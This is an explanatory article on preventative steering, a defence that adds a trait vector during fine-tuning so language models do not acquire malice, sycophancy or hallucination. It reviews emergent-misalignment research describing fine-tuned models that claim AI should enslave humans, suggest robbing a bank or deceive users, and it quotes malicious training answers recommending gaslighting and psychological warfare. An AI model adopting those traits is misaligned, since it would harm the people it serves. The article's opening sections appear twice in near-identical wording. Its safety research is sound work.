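# Preventative steering: adding a trait vector during fine-tuning so that a language model does not acquire the trait

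## What are trait vectors, and why do models pick up unwanted traits in fine-tuning?

Preventative steering is meant to keep a language model from acquiring an unwanted trait, such as malice, flattery or a habit of making things up, when it is fine-tuned on data that would normally teach it that trait. During training, developers add to the model's internal activations a vector that strengthens the trait, and they remove the vector before anyone uses the model. They hope that because the vector already supplies the trait, training will not build it into the model's weights.

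Anthropic introduced preventative steering in August 2025 in *Persona vectors*, its announcement of a paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey. The team worked with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Anthropic compared the method to a vaccine, saying that a dose of "evil" makes the model more resilient to "evil" training data. The analogy is loose, as Anthropic acknowledged, because a vaccine works by causing a reaction that the body retains, whereas Anthropic's explanation of preventative steering is that the weights no longer have to change in response to the data.

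### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It does this using weights, which are numbers that stay the same from one text to the next, and activations, which are numbers it computes for each text. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples.

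The quantity that training reduces is the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1. For each weight *w*, gradient descent works out how the loss *L* would change if *w* moved slightly, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers it:

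*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Under this rule, any change to the weights that makes the examples more probable counts as an improvement, whether or not it teaches the model what the developers intended, and even if it also alters the model's behaviour on all other inputs.

Most experiments on preventative steering use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is multiplied by a constant and added to *W*. If *W* is 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million entries. A rank-64 adapter for it has a 4,000-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-4,000 matrix, with 512,000 entries in total, or about 3% as many. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) used adapters of this rank and made three passes through the data in *Shifting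 the Gradient*, a study of how defensive training methods work.

Almost all the models in this literature are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Because later layers all read the same running total, a vector that someone adds at one layer can influence everything the model computes after it. Steering exploits this. If *h* is the residual stream at some layer, *v* the vector and ε a number that sets the strength (the steering coefficient), the model carries on with

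*h* + ε*v*

in place of *h*. The weights do not change. Subtracting the vector while a trained model generates text is inference-time steering, the older and more obvious use of the same tool.

### The trait vector

A trait vector is the direction that separates a model's activations when it shows a trait from its activations when it does not. Chen and colleagues call it a persona vector. To get one, researchers collect answers that display the trait and answers that avoid it, run the model on both sets, average the residual stream over the tokens of the answers, and subtract:

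*v* = (mean activation on trait-showing answers) − (mean activation on trait-free answers)

Here is an invented example with two coordinates, though real residual streams have thousands. Suppose two malicious answers have average activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the malicious mean gives the malice vector *v* = (3, 4), which has length 5.

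A new activation, *h* = (2, 1), has a component of (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2 along the malice vector *v*. Adding half of *v* gives (3.5, 3), whose component along *v* is 4.5. Subtracting half gives (0.5, −1), with a component of −0.5. In both cases the component at right angles to *v* stays at 1, so the intervention changes only the component along *v* at the layer where it is applied. It may change other components in later layers, because they respond non-linearly to the shifted activation.

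Subtracting two averages does not by itself show that the resulting vector produces the behaviour. Researchers test this by adding the vector to an ordinary model and reading its output. Anthropic reported that the "evil" vector led the model to talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector led it to flatter the user, and the hallucination vector led it to invent information. *VSPO* (2026) traces this use of vectors to methods such as Activation Addition and Contrastive Activation Addition, which shifted a model's outputs in the same way without changing its weights. One weakness of defining the vector by subtraction is that it also captures other ways the malicious answers may differ from the harmless ones, such as tone or willingness to comply with a request.

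### How narrow data produces broad traits

Some training data openly displays the trait. In one example from Grant and colleagues' "evil" data, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting, intermittent reinforcement and isolation. A model trained to imitate thousands of such answers unsurprisingly becomes malicious.

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data can also produce harmful behaviour far outside it, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of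 a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. With GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%.

Other narrow data has similar effects. Anthropic trained models on wrong answers to school-level maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, and malice, sycophancy and hallucination all increased. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law, maths and car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, while matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, among other things. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

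Fine-tuning a model on wrong advice about cars can change what it says about bank robbery. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) describes two ways a model can fit such data. It can learn the specific task ("write code with vulnerabilities"), or it can become the type of assistant that would deceive its users. Both make the training examples more probable, and nothing in gradient descent favors the one the developers would choose. The second may often be easier to learn, since a single shift along a direction the model already has can help it fit thousands of examples.

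Two results support this reading. Betley and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same insecure code, but had users explicitly ask for it for purposes such as teaching. The broad misalignment did not appear, so the code alone was not responsible, and what it implied about the assistant seems to have mattered. Wang and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, to GPT-4o and found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in all their misaligned models. Pushing the original model along that feature's direction made it misaligned, and pushing the misaligned models the other way suppressed the behaviour. If a bad trait enters largely along one direction, it makes sense to supply a vector in that direction during training.

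Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more malicious when the prompt was closer to that centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 pairings of model and dataset. Rewriting the same content from advice to code, or from code to advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The misalignment direction also varied between datasets. In the model Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04).

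I don't think this rules out a shared trait direction, because training could strengthen that direction mainly for prompts that resemble the training data. But it is a reason to expect a single malice vector to work better for some training sets than others.

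## What are trait vectors, and why do models pick up unwanted traits in fine-tuning?

Preventative steering is a way to fine-tune a language model on data that would normally teach it an unwanted trait, such as malice, flattery or making things up. During training, developers strengthen the trait by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, then remove the vector before anyone uses the model. They hope that because the vector already supplies the trait, training will not build it into the model's weights.

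Anthropic introduced the method in August 2025 in *Persona vectors*, its announcement of a paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey. The team worked with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Anthropic compared the procedure to a vaccine, since giving the model a dose of "evil" makes it more resilient to "evil" training data. The company called the analogy loose, and it is, because a vaccine works by causing a lasting reaction in the body, whereas Anthropic explains that preventative steering works by removing the need for the weights to change in response to the data.

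### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights are the numbers that stay the same from one text to the next, and its activations are the numbers it computes for each text. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1. For each weight *w*, gradient descent works out how the loss *L* would change if *w* moved slightly, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers it:

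*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The rule doesn't encode what the developers wanted the model to learn, so any change to the weights that makes the examples more probable counts as an improvement, even if it also changes the model's behaviour on all other inputs.

Experiments on preventative steering commonly use low-rank adapters, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than training all the weights. The original weight matrix *W* stays frozen, and training adjusts only two smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product *BA*, multiplied by a constant, is added to *W*. If *W* is 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million entries. A rank-64 adapter for it consists of a 4,000-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-4,000 matrix, which together have 512,000 entries, about 3% as many. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026), a study of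 how defensive training methods work, used adapters of this rank and made three passes through the data.

Almost all the models in this literature are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Because later layers all read the same running total, a vector that someone adds at one layer can influence everything the model computes after it. If *h* is the residual stream at some layer, *v* the vector and ε a number that sets the strength (the steering coefficient), the model carries on with

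*h* + ε*v*

in place of *h*. The addition itself leaves the weights alone. Subtracting the vector while a trained model generates text is inference-time steering, the more obvious use of the same tool.

### The trait vector

A trait vector is the direction that separates a model's activations when it shows a trait from its activations when it does not. Chen and colleagues call it a persona vector. To get one, researchers collect answers that display the trait and answers that avoid it, run the model on both sets, average the residual stream over the tokens of the answers, and subtract:

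*v* = (mean activation on trait-showing answers) − (mean activation on trait-free answers)

Suppose a model's residual stream had only two coordinates, rather than the thousands it has in practice. Two malicious answers have average activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), so their mean is (5, 6). Two harmless answers have average activations (1, 3) and (3, 1), so their mean is (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the malicious mean gives the malice vector *v* = (3, 4), which has length 5.

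Now take a new activation, *h* = (2, 1). Its component along the malice vector *v* is (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2. Adding half of *v* gives (3.5, 3), whose component along *v* is 4.5. Subtracting half gives (0.5, −1), whose component along *v* is −0.5. In both cases the component at right angles to *v* stays at 1. The intervention therefore changes only the component along *v* at the layer where it is applied, but other components may change in later layers, because those layers respond non-linearly to the shifted activation.

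Subtracting two averages finds a difference but does not by itself establish that the difference produces the behaviour. To test this, researchers add the vector to an ordinary model and read its output. Anthropic reported that the "evil" vector led the model to talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector led it to flatter the user, and the hallucination vector led it to invent information. *VSPO* (2026) traces the idea to methods such as Activation Addition and Contrastive Activation Addition, which shifted a model's outputs without updating its weights. One weakness of defining the vector by subtraction is that it also captures any other differences between the malicious and harmless answers, such as tone or willingness to comply with a request.

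### How narrow data produces broad traits

Some training data displays the trait openly. In one example from the "evil" data of Grant and colleagues, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting, intermittent reinforcement and isolation. We don't need a special theory to explain why a model that learns to imitate many such answers becomes malicious.

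Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data can also produce harmful behaviour far outside it, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes that were not pointed out. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. With GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

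Other narrow data has similar effects. After Anthropic trained a model on wrong answers to maths questions, it showed malice, sycophancy and hallucination. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law, maths and car maintenance. Every set made the model misaligned, while matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

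Fine-tuning a model on wrong advice about cars can lead it to suggest bank robbery. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, describe two ways a model can fit such data. It can learn the specific task, such as writing code with vulnerabilities, or it can become the type of assistant that would deceive its users. Both make the training examples more probable, and gradient descent does not favour the one the developers would choose. The second may often be easier, since a single shift along a direction the model already has can help it fit thousands of examples at once.

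Two results support this reading. Betley and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching purposes. Similar misalignment did not appear, so the code alone was not responsible, and what it implied about the assistant's intent seems to have mattered. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, and found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Adding that feature's direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the behaviour. If fine-tuning produces a bad trait largely by shifting activations along one direction, it makes sense to add a vector in that direction during training.

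Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the training data in the original model's activations. Fine-tuned models gave more malicious answers to prompts nearer the centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 pairings of model and dataset. Rewriting the same content from advice into code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. The misalignment direction also varied between datasets. In the model Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code had almost no similarity (−0.04).

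These findings are consistent with a shared trait direction, because training could strengthen it mainly for prompts that resemble the training data. But they give reason to expect that a single malice vector will work better for some training sets than others.

### How common the problem is

Emergent misalignment is less universal than the early results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the GPT-4o finding and then fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They trained each model twice with different random seeds and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so with one seed, and the remaining seven with neither.

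That low count came from fine-tuning on insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned on the same benchmark. This is partly unsurprising, since the benchmark's questions are about harm and safety, and so is reckless medical advice. On TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, seven of the 12 got worse.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering eight open models, 13 datasets and eight kinds of bad behaviour. It scores susceptibility from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst attainable). Averaged over the datasets, scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. This fits poorly with Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation between size and misalignment, but the largest model here had 70 billion parameters,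 so the study could not test for a threshold at 200 billion. It also used only one seed per combination. Ministral's score may be inflated because the model lost almost seven points of general capability in training, and Qwen3.8's may be low simply because the adapters had little effect on its unusual architecture.

Small features of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but the quick recovery largely vanished when the researchers evened out the lengths of the answers. Wang and colleagues found that incorrect answers written by people, rather than by a model, caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

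So it is uncertain how often ordinary fine-tuning gives models unwanted traits. Experiments on preventative steering mostly avoid this uncertainty by using data that reliably instils the trait, even in small models. For example, in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, and trait expression rose from 4–34% to 89–100%.

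### How researchers measure the result

The main measure is the trait expression score. Grant and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model 20 open-ended questions and collected 10 answers to each. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated all 200 answers from 0 to 100 against a description of the trait. For malice, it assessed whether the answer actively seeks to harm, manipulate or cause suffering. The score is the average rating, so a score of 40 can mean that every answer is somewhat malicious, or that two in five are extremely malicious and the rest are not malicious. The misalignment rates above instead measure the share of answers past a threshold.

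Judges of this kind are imperfect. When Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with those of their own judge, GPT-5.4. Judge error is unlikely to account for a fall from 90 to 30 on such a scale, but a gap of three or four points between two methods is less reliable evidence of a real difference.

Coherence is a separate rating of whether an answer makes sense. On Domingues and colleagues' scale, 0 is nonsense, 50 is partly meaningful but confused, and 100 is clear. Without this rating, an intervention that made a model produce nonsense could appear to have removed an unwanted trait, since nonsense is rarely malicious. Some studies discard incoherent answers before counting the harmful ones, which solves that problem but leaves a smaller and possibly skewed sample.

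MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Chen and Arditi use it to check whether steering has damaged a model's general knowledge and abilities. A steady score suggests that it has not, but MMLU does not test whether the model has learned what the fine-tuning was meant to teach, or whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

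## How is preventative steering carried out?

In preventative steering, the developer extracts a trait vector from the original model, then adds it to the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. Neither step takes much compute with small models. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared defences that companies selling fine-tuning could adopt, and they put the one-off extraction at under one GPU-hour for the models they tested. Grant and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on a single H100 chip to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,681 examples with the vector added.

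### The procedure

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) give a detailed recipe in *Inoculation Adapters*. They adapted it from Chen and colleagues as a baseline for their own defence. The numbers in steps 2 to 6 come from *Inoculation Adapters*.

1. Describe the unwanted trait in a sentence or two, for example "seeks to harm, manipulate or cause suffering". A judge model will later use this description to rate answers.
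2. Write pairs of contrasting system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its absence. Also write questions that give the model an opening to show the trait. GPT-4.1 wrote five pairs of prompts and 50 questions.
3. Have the original model answer every question under every prompt. With ten answers each time, this gives 2,500 answers that should show the trait and 2,500 that should not.
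4. Have the judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Keep a pair of answers only if the first scores at least 50 for the trait, the second scores below 50, and both score at least 50 for coherence.
5. Run the remaining answers through the original model and record the residual stream. Average it over the tokens of each response, leaving out the prompt, and then over all the responses in each set.
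6. Subtract the trait-free average from the trait-showing average. Do this for each pair of prompts and average the five resulting vectors.
7. Add the vector to the original model while it generates text, and check that the trait appears. Use the same test to choose a layer, and pick a range of coefficients to try.
8. Fine-tune the model on the real training data, adding the vector on every forward pass (each time the model processes a batch of text).
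9. Stop adding the vector. The weights need no correction, because the vector was never part of them.
10. Evaluate the model without the vector. Measure the trait, coherence and whatever the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, and compare the results with those of a model trained on the same data at a coefficient of zero.

Step 5 leaves the prompt out of the average because the two sets of prompts differ by design. Including it would make the vector reflect the wording of the instructions. The vector probably still reflects some of that wording, since the model's activations on each response token depend on the prompt.

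### What training changes

During step 8, the model computes

*h′* = *h* + ε*v*

where *h* is the chosen layer's residual stream at one token position, *v* is the trait vector for that layer and ε is the steering coefficient.

Gradient descent updates only the LoRA matrices *A* and *B*, or *W* itself in full fine-tuning. The loss depends on *v* because the later layers compute the model's predictions from *h′*, but *v* and ε stay fixed. The developer doesn't extract the vector again as the model changes.

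With the malice vector from the earlier example, *v* = (3, 4), and with *h* = (2, 1) and ε = 2, the later layers receive (8, 9). If a training step changes the adapters in the earlier layers so that *h* becomes (1.9, 0.8), the later layers receive (7.9, 8.8). When the developer removes the vector after training, the later layers receive (1.9, 0.8). The finished model therefore keeps the small change that training made to *h* but not the large shift that the developer added. The adapters in the later layers also learned from shifted inputs that they will not receive in use, so the developer would learn little about the finished model by evaluating it with the vector still in place.

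Adding the vector takes only a few lines of code. Tang and colleagues did it with a forward hook, a function that runs whenever a layer produces its output. Deleting the hook stops the addition.

### Choosing the contrast prompts

The trait-free prompt can be neutral or instruct the model to show the opposite of the trait. Grant and colleagues used the neutral "You are a helpful assistant." for malice and hallucination. For sycophancy and several harmless styles, they also asked for the opposite behaviour, for example by including "Always speak in plain, standard English." in the trait-free prompts for pirate speech. Asking for the opposite probably separates the two sets of answers more cleanly, but it also changes what the vector represents. A sycophancy vector made this way points from bluntness to flattery, and an ordinary assistant may lie between the two.

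The trait-showing prompt can be close to the training task or far from it. For a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports, Riché and colleagues built one vector from the prompt "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." and another from "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They built a third from a prompt about a villainous adviser, chosen from ten rewordings of the "evil" prompt because it drew out the most misalignment.

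A close prompt should match the data better, but its vector may also encode the subject matter, which the developer may want the model to learn. A distant prompt avoids this problem and can serve for many datasets, but it may miss the direction in which a particular dataset pushes the model. Li and colleagues found near-zero similarity between the misalignment directions for medical advice and insecure code, which suggests that this risk is real. Riché and colleagues reported the best of the three vectors for each dataset, so their headline results do not show which kind of prompt is better.

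On the datasets of bad medical and financial advice, too few answers to the close prompts passed the filter in step 4, a problem that the general prompts did not have. When fewer than eight pairs of answers survived, Riché and colleagues dropped the coherence requirement and kept the 100 pairs of answers with the largest gap in trait score for each pair of prompts. They had to do the same for three traits chosen because prompts could not reliably produce them, including writing in a cipher that the model did not know. This gave the method the best chance of working, but a vector built from the best of a set of poor examples may not represent the trait at all.

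Grant and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for malicious answers 1,000 times, but the judge rated none of them malicious because nearly all were refusals. The resulting vector separated refusals from normal answers. Adding it during training gave no protection, and adding it during generation made the model produce incoherent text. They instead recorded Qwen3-4B's activations as it processed 759 pairs of answers written by a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The vector from these activations did make Qwen3-4B malicious.

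This is a good reason to test a vector before training with it (step 7), although the test can be wrong. On the same Qwen3-4B, adding a pirate vector at a coefficient of 3 did not make the model talk like a pirate, yet training with that vector at the same strength almost completely blocked pirate speech. If a vector fails the test, the developer should therefore go back and read the answers it was computed from, but the vector may still work.

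The vector in Grant and colleagues' main experiment fits the training data unusually well because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated both the malicious training answers and the answers used to compute the vector, under prompts meant to make it malicious. The fit will probably be looser for developers who train on data from customers or the web.

### Choosing layers and token positions

To choose a single layer, researchers can add the vector at one layer at a time while the original model generates text, then pick the layer where the text shows the trait most strongly. Riché and colleagues used the layers that Chen and colleagues had found this way, such as layer 20 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The best layer can depend on the trait. Tang and colleagues, who also relied on earlier work, steered the same model at layer 20 for sycophancy but at layer 16 for hallucination.

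When no one had compared steering at different layers of a model, both Tang and colleagues and Grant and colleagues chose a layer at about the same relative depth as one used in another model. For example, layer 20 of 28 becomes layer 34 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B. This method is convenient but unreliable. It led Grant and colleagues to layer 23 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Tang and colleagues followed published choices and used layer 16. The two groups were steering different traits, which may explain some of the difference. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly chosen layer may have weakened their results for the 14-billion-parameter model.

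Chen and Arditi added vectors at every layer instead. This avoids having to pick one layer, but the additions build up because the residual stream carries each of them forward. Suppose a three-layer model has trait vectors that all point the same way and have lengths 1, 2 and 3. Adding the full vector at each layer with a coefficient of 1 would give a total push of 6, if the layers did not react to it. Adding only the increase from one layer to the next (1, 1 and 1) would give a total of 3, which matches the trait vector at the last layer. Anyone who steers at all layers needs to choose between these methods and report which one they used.

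Both Grant and colleagues and Riché and colleagues added the vector at every token position, including those of the user's question. One can instead steer only the response, where the model shows the trait. Steering every position is simpler to implement, and it also affects the response indirectly, because the model uses its activations for the question when it writes the answer.

### Choosing which tokens count towards the loss

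A training example contains a question and a response, and the developer can compute the loss on both or on the response alone. If the loss covers all tokens, the model also learns to predict what users write. Riché and colleagues computed the loss on the response alone, while Grant and colleagues computed it on all tokens.

Whether the loss is computed only on responses seems to matter little for preventative steering. When Grant and colleagues repeated their main experiment with the loss on responses only, their selection rule gave the same coefficient, and the final malice score was 33.9 instead of 33.3. This comparison covers one trait in one model.

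### Setting the coefficient

If the coefficient is too small, the model still acquires the trait. If it is too large, training can ruin the model or keep it from learning things the developer wants. With a coefficient of 100, Grant and colleagues got a model that wrote strings of programming terms and word fragments. The example they give scored zero for both malice and coherence.

Every coefficient needs its own training run, so most studies try only a few. Riché and colleagues tried 1 and 5, and kept 5 because it worked better. Kaczér and colleagues also settled on 5, as a compromise between preventing broad misalignment and letting the model learn the narrow task in its training data. Tang and colleagues trained at 13 coefficients from 0 to 3 for each of six combinations of model and trait, and reported the whole range rather than choosing one value.

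Grant and colleagues used a more formal rule to choose the steering coefficient, so that they could compare preventative steering fairly with inoculation prompting. In that defence, the training prompts tell the model to show the trait, and the instruction is dropped when the model is in use. They rewrote their malicious training answers in capital letters, so that the model would learn a harmless habit along with the harmful trait. A model trained without any defence wrote 99.4% of its letters as capitals. They then weakened inoculation prompting until the model learned at least half of this habit, which gave 54.8% capitals, and looked for the steering coefficient that came closest to that figure. The model wrote 79.4% capitals with a coefficient of 1.5, 50.8% with 2 and 11.5% with 3. They chose 2, using different questions from those behind their reported results.

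This rule makes two methods comparable, but it doesn't find the best coefficient for a developer. Someone who cares far more about avoiding malice than about preserving style would choose a higher coefficient. The rule also failed for four of the traits studied. With pirate speech, for example, inoculation prompting blocked the capitals at every strength tried, so there was nothing to match and the coefficient stayed at its default of 2.

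### Settings in the main studies

| Study | Models | Layers steered | Coefficient | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Arditi | Qwen2.5-7B | All | Several tried; 1.25 singled out when teaching new facts | New facts; medical answers |
| Grant and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-7B; three others | One (20 of 28, or the same relative depth) | 2 in the main runs; 0.5 to 9 tried | LoRA rank 64, three passes, loss on all tokens |
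| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Llama-3.1-8B | One (from 16 to 34, depending on model and trait) | 0 to 3, in steps of 0.25 | Sycophantic or hallucinated answers |
| Riché and colleagues | Six models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | One (20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B) | 5; 1 also tried | LoRA rank 32, usually one pass, loss on responses |
| Kaczér and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | One | 5 | LoRA rank 32; insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice |

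### Why the coefficients are not comparable

At a single layer, the size of the push is the coefficient multiplied by the length of the vector, ε‖*v*‖. The length depends on the model, the layer, the prompts and how strictly the researchers filtered the answers. Riché and colleagues therefore did not necessarily steer two and a half times as hard as Grant and colleagues, even though their coefficient in the table is two and a half times as large. For example, a coefficient of 2 with a vector of length 5 gives a larger push (10) than a coefficient of 5 with a vector of length 1 (5).

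Pushes of equal size can have different effects. A push of 10 is large if the residual stream has a typical length of 20 and small if it has a typical length of 200. Steering at all layers also adds the build-up described above, so Chen and Arditi's coefficient of 1.25 may be a stronger intervention than a coefficient of 2 at one layer. Grant and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, while Riché's and Kaczér's groups both used 0.0001, so steering had to counteract training of different strength.

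The capital-letters rule shows roughly how much the coefficient can vary between models and traits. For malice, it selected a coefficient of 2 in Qwen3-4B, 3 in Qwen2.5-14B and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B. Within Qwen2.5-7B, it selected 2 for sycophancy and 9 for hallucination. Some of this spread comes from the rule itself, because it had to match the strength of inoculation prompting, which also varied from case to case.

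Steering coefficients are safer to compare within one model and layer, provided the vectors have similar lengths. Grant and colleagues checked the lengths of their malice and sycophancy vectors at layer 20 before comparing them. Researchers could make comparisons across studies easier by reporting ε‖*v*‖, as a fraction of the typical length of the residual stream at the steered layer, alongside the coefficient.

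## How much does it reduce acquired malice, sycophancy and hallucination?

Preventative steering can remove most of the malice or sycophancy that a model would otherwise acquire, but at moderate coefficients it often leaves a substantial amount. Steering a single layer does little to reduce hallucination, although the method's developers report success when they steered every layer while teaching a model new facts. The method works best on simple stylistic habits, such as talking like a pirate.

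Anthropic originally claimed that preventative steering effectively maintains good behaviour when a model trains on data that would otherwise give it bad traits. Two later studies measured the effect. Grant and colleagues focused on malice but also tested six other traits, while Tang and colleagues studied sycophancy and hallucination. Both groups steered a single layer in their main tests. The figures below are trait expression scores.

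### Malice

Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on moderate and heavy versions of their "evil" data, which answer the same questions with different degrees of malice. For a question about how to make someone more open-minded, the heavy answer recommends gaslighting, while the moderate answer suggests exploiting emotional vulnerabilities and depriving the person of sleep. The original model scored 0 for malice.

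The moderate data raised the malice score to 34.3 without a defence and to 1.3 with the malice vector added at a coefficient of 2. The heavy data raised it to 91.7 without a defence and to 33.3 with the same vector and coefficient. So a coefficient that prevents nearly all the malice from one dataset can leave about a third of the malice from a harsher one.

The steered model's scores on the heavy data's test varied widely, and 30% of its answers scored 50 or more. Asked how to handle conflicts between groups, it gave one answer that scored 0 and talked about addressing "larger structural issues", and another that scored 90 and advised targeting the most vulnerable group first and using psychological warfare. This question is not typical, because the researchers chose it for its wide range of scores. Still, a developer could hardly release a model that gives clearly malicious answers this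 often, even if steering had cut its average score by almost two-thirds.

Higher coefficients gave more protection. On the heavy data, the malice score was 63.3 at a coefficient of 1, 44.5 at 1.5, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 lowered the score by about 30 points, as did raising it from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 9. The model still wrote coherently at 9. When Grant and colleagues used the version of the data written in capital letters, the steered model scored 89.3 for coherence at that coefficient, compared with 80.3 for the undefended model. However, such strong steering also blocks most of the harmless capitalisation habit.

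Adding a random vector of the same length as the trait vector left 98% of the malice in place, so the trait vector's protection depends on its direction, not just on how much it disturbs the activations.

Grant and colleagues also tested the model every 50 steps during training, which lasted about 440 steps. With preventative steering, malice jumped early and then levelled off. With inoculation prompting, it rose gradually. In a separate experiment with a single pass through the data, malice reached 23.6 with steering and 90.0 with no defense. The learning rate fell to zero sooner in that experiment, so its result isn't directly comparable with the checkpoints from the first, but it also suggests that most of the remaining malice appears early. If this holds more widely, developers could test an early checkpoint to learn whether their steering coefficient is high enough before finishing the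 run.

The protection was weaker in the three other models that Grant and colleagues trained on the heavy data. The "chosen coefficient" in the table is the one they selected for each model using their capital-letters rule.

| Model | No defence | Chosen coefficient | Score at chosen coefficient | Score at coefficient 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7 | 2 | 33.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 2 | 42.2 | 12.7 |
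| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.6 | 3 | 62.5 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 6 | 55.8 | 23.1 |

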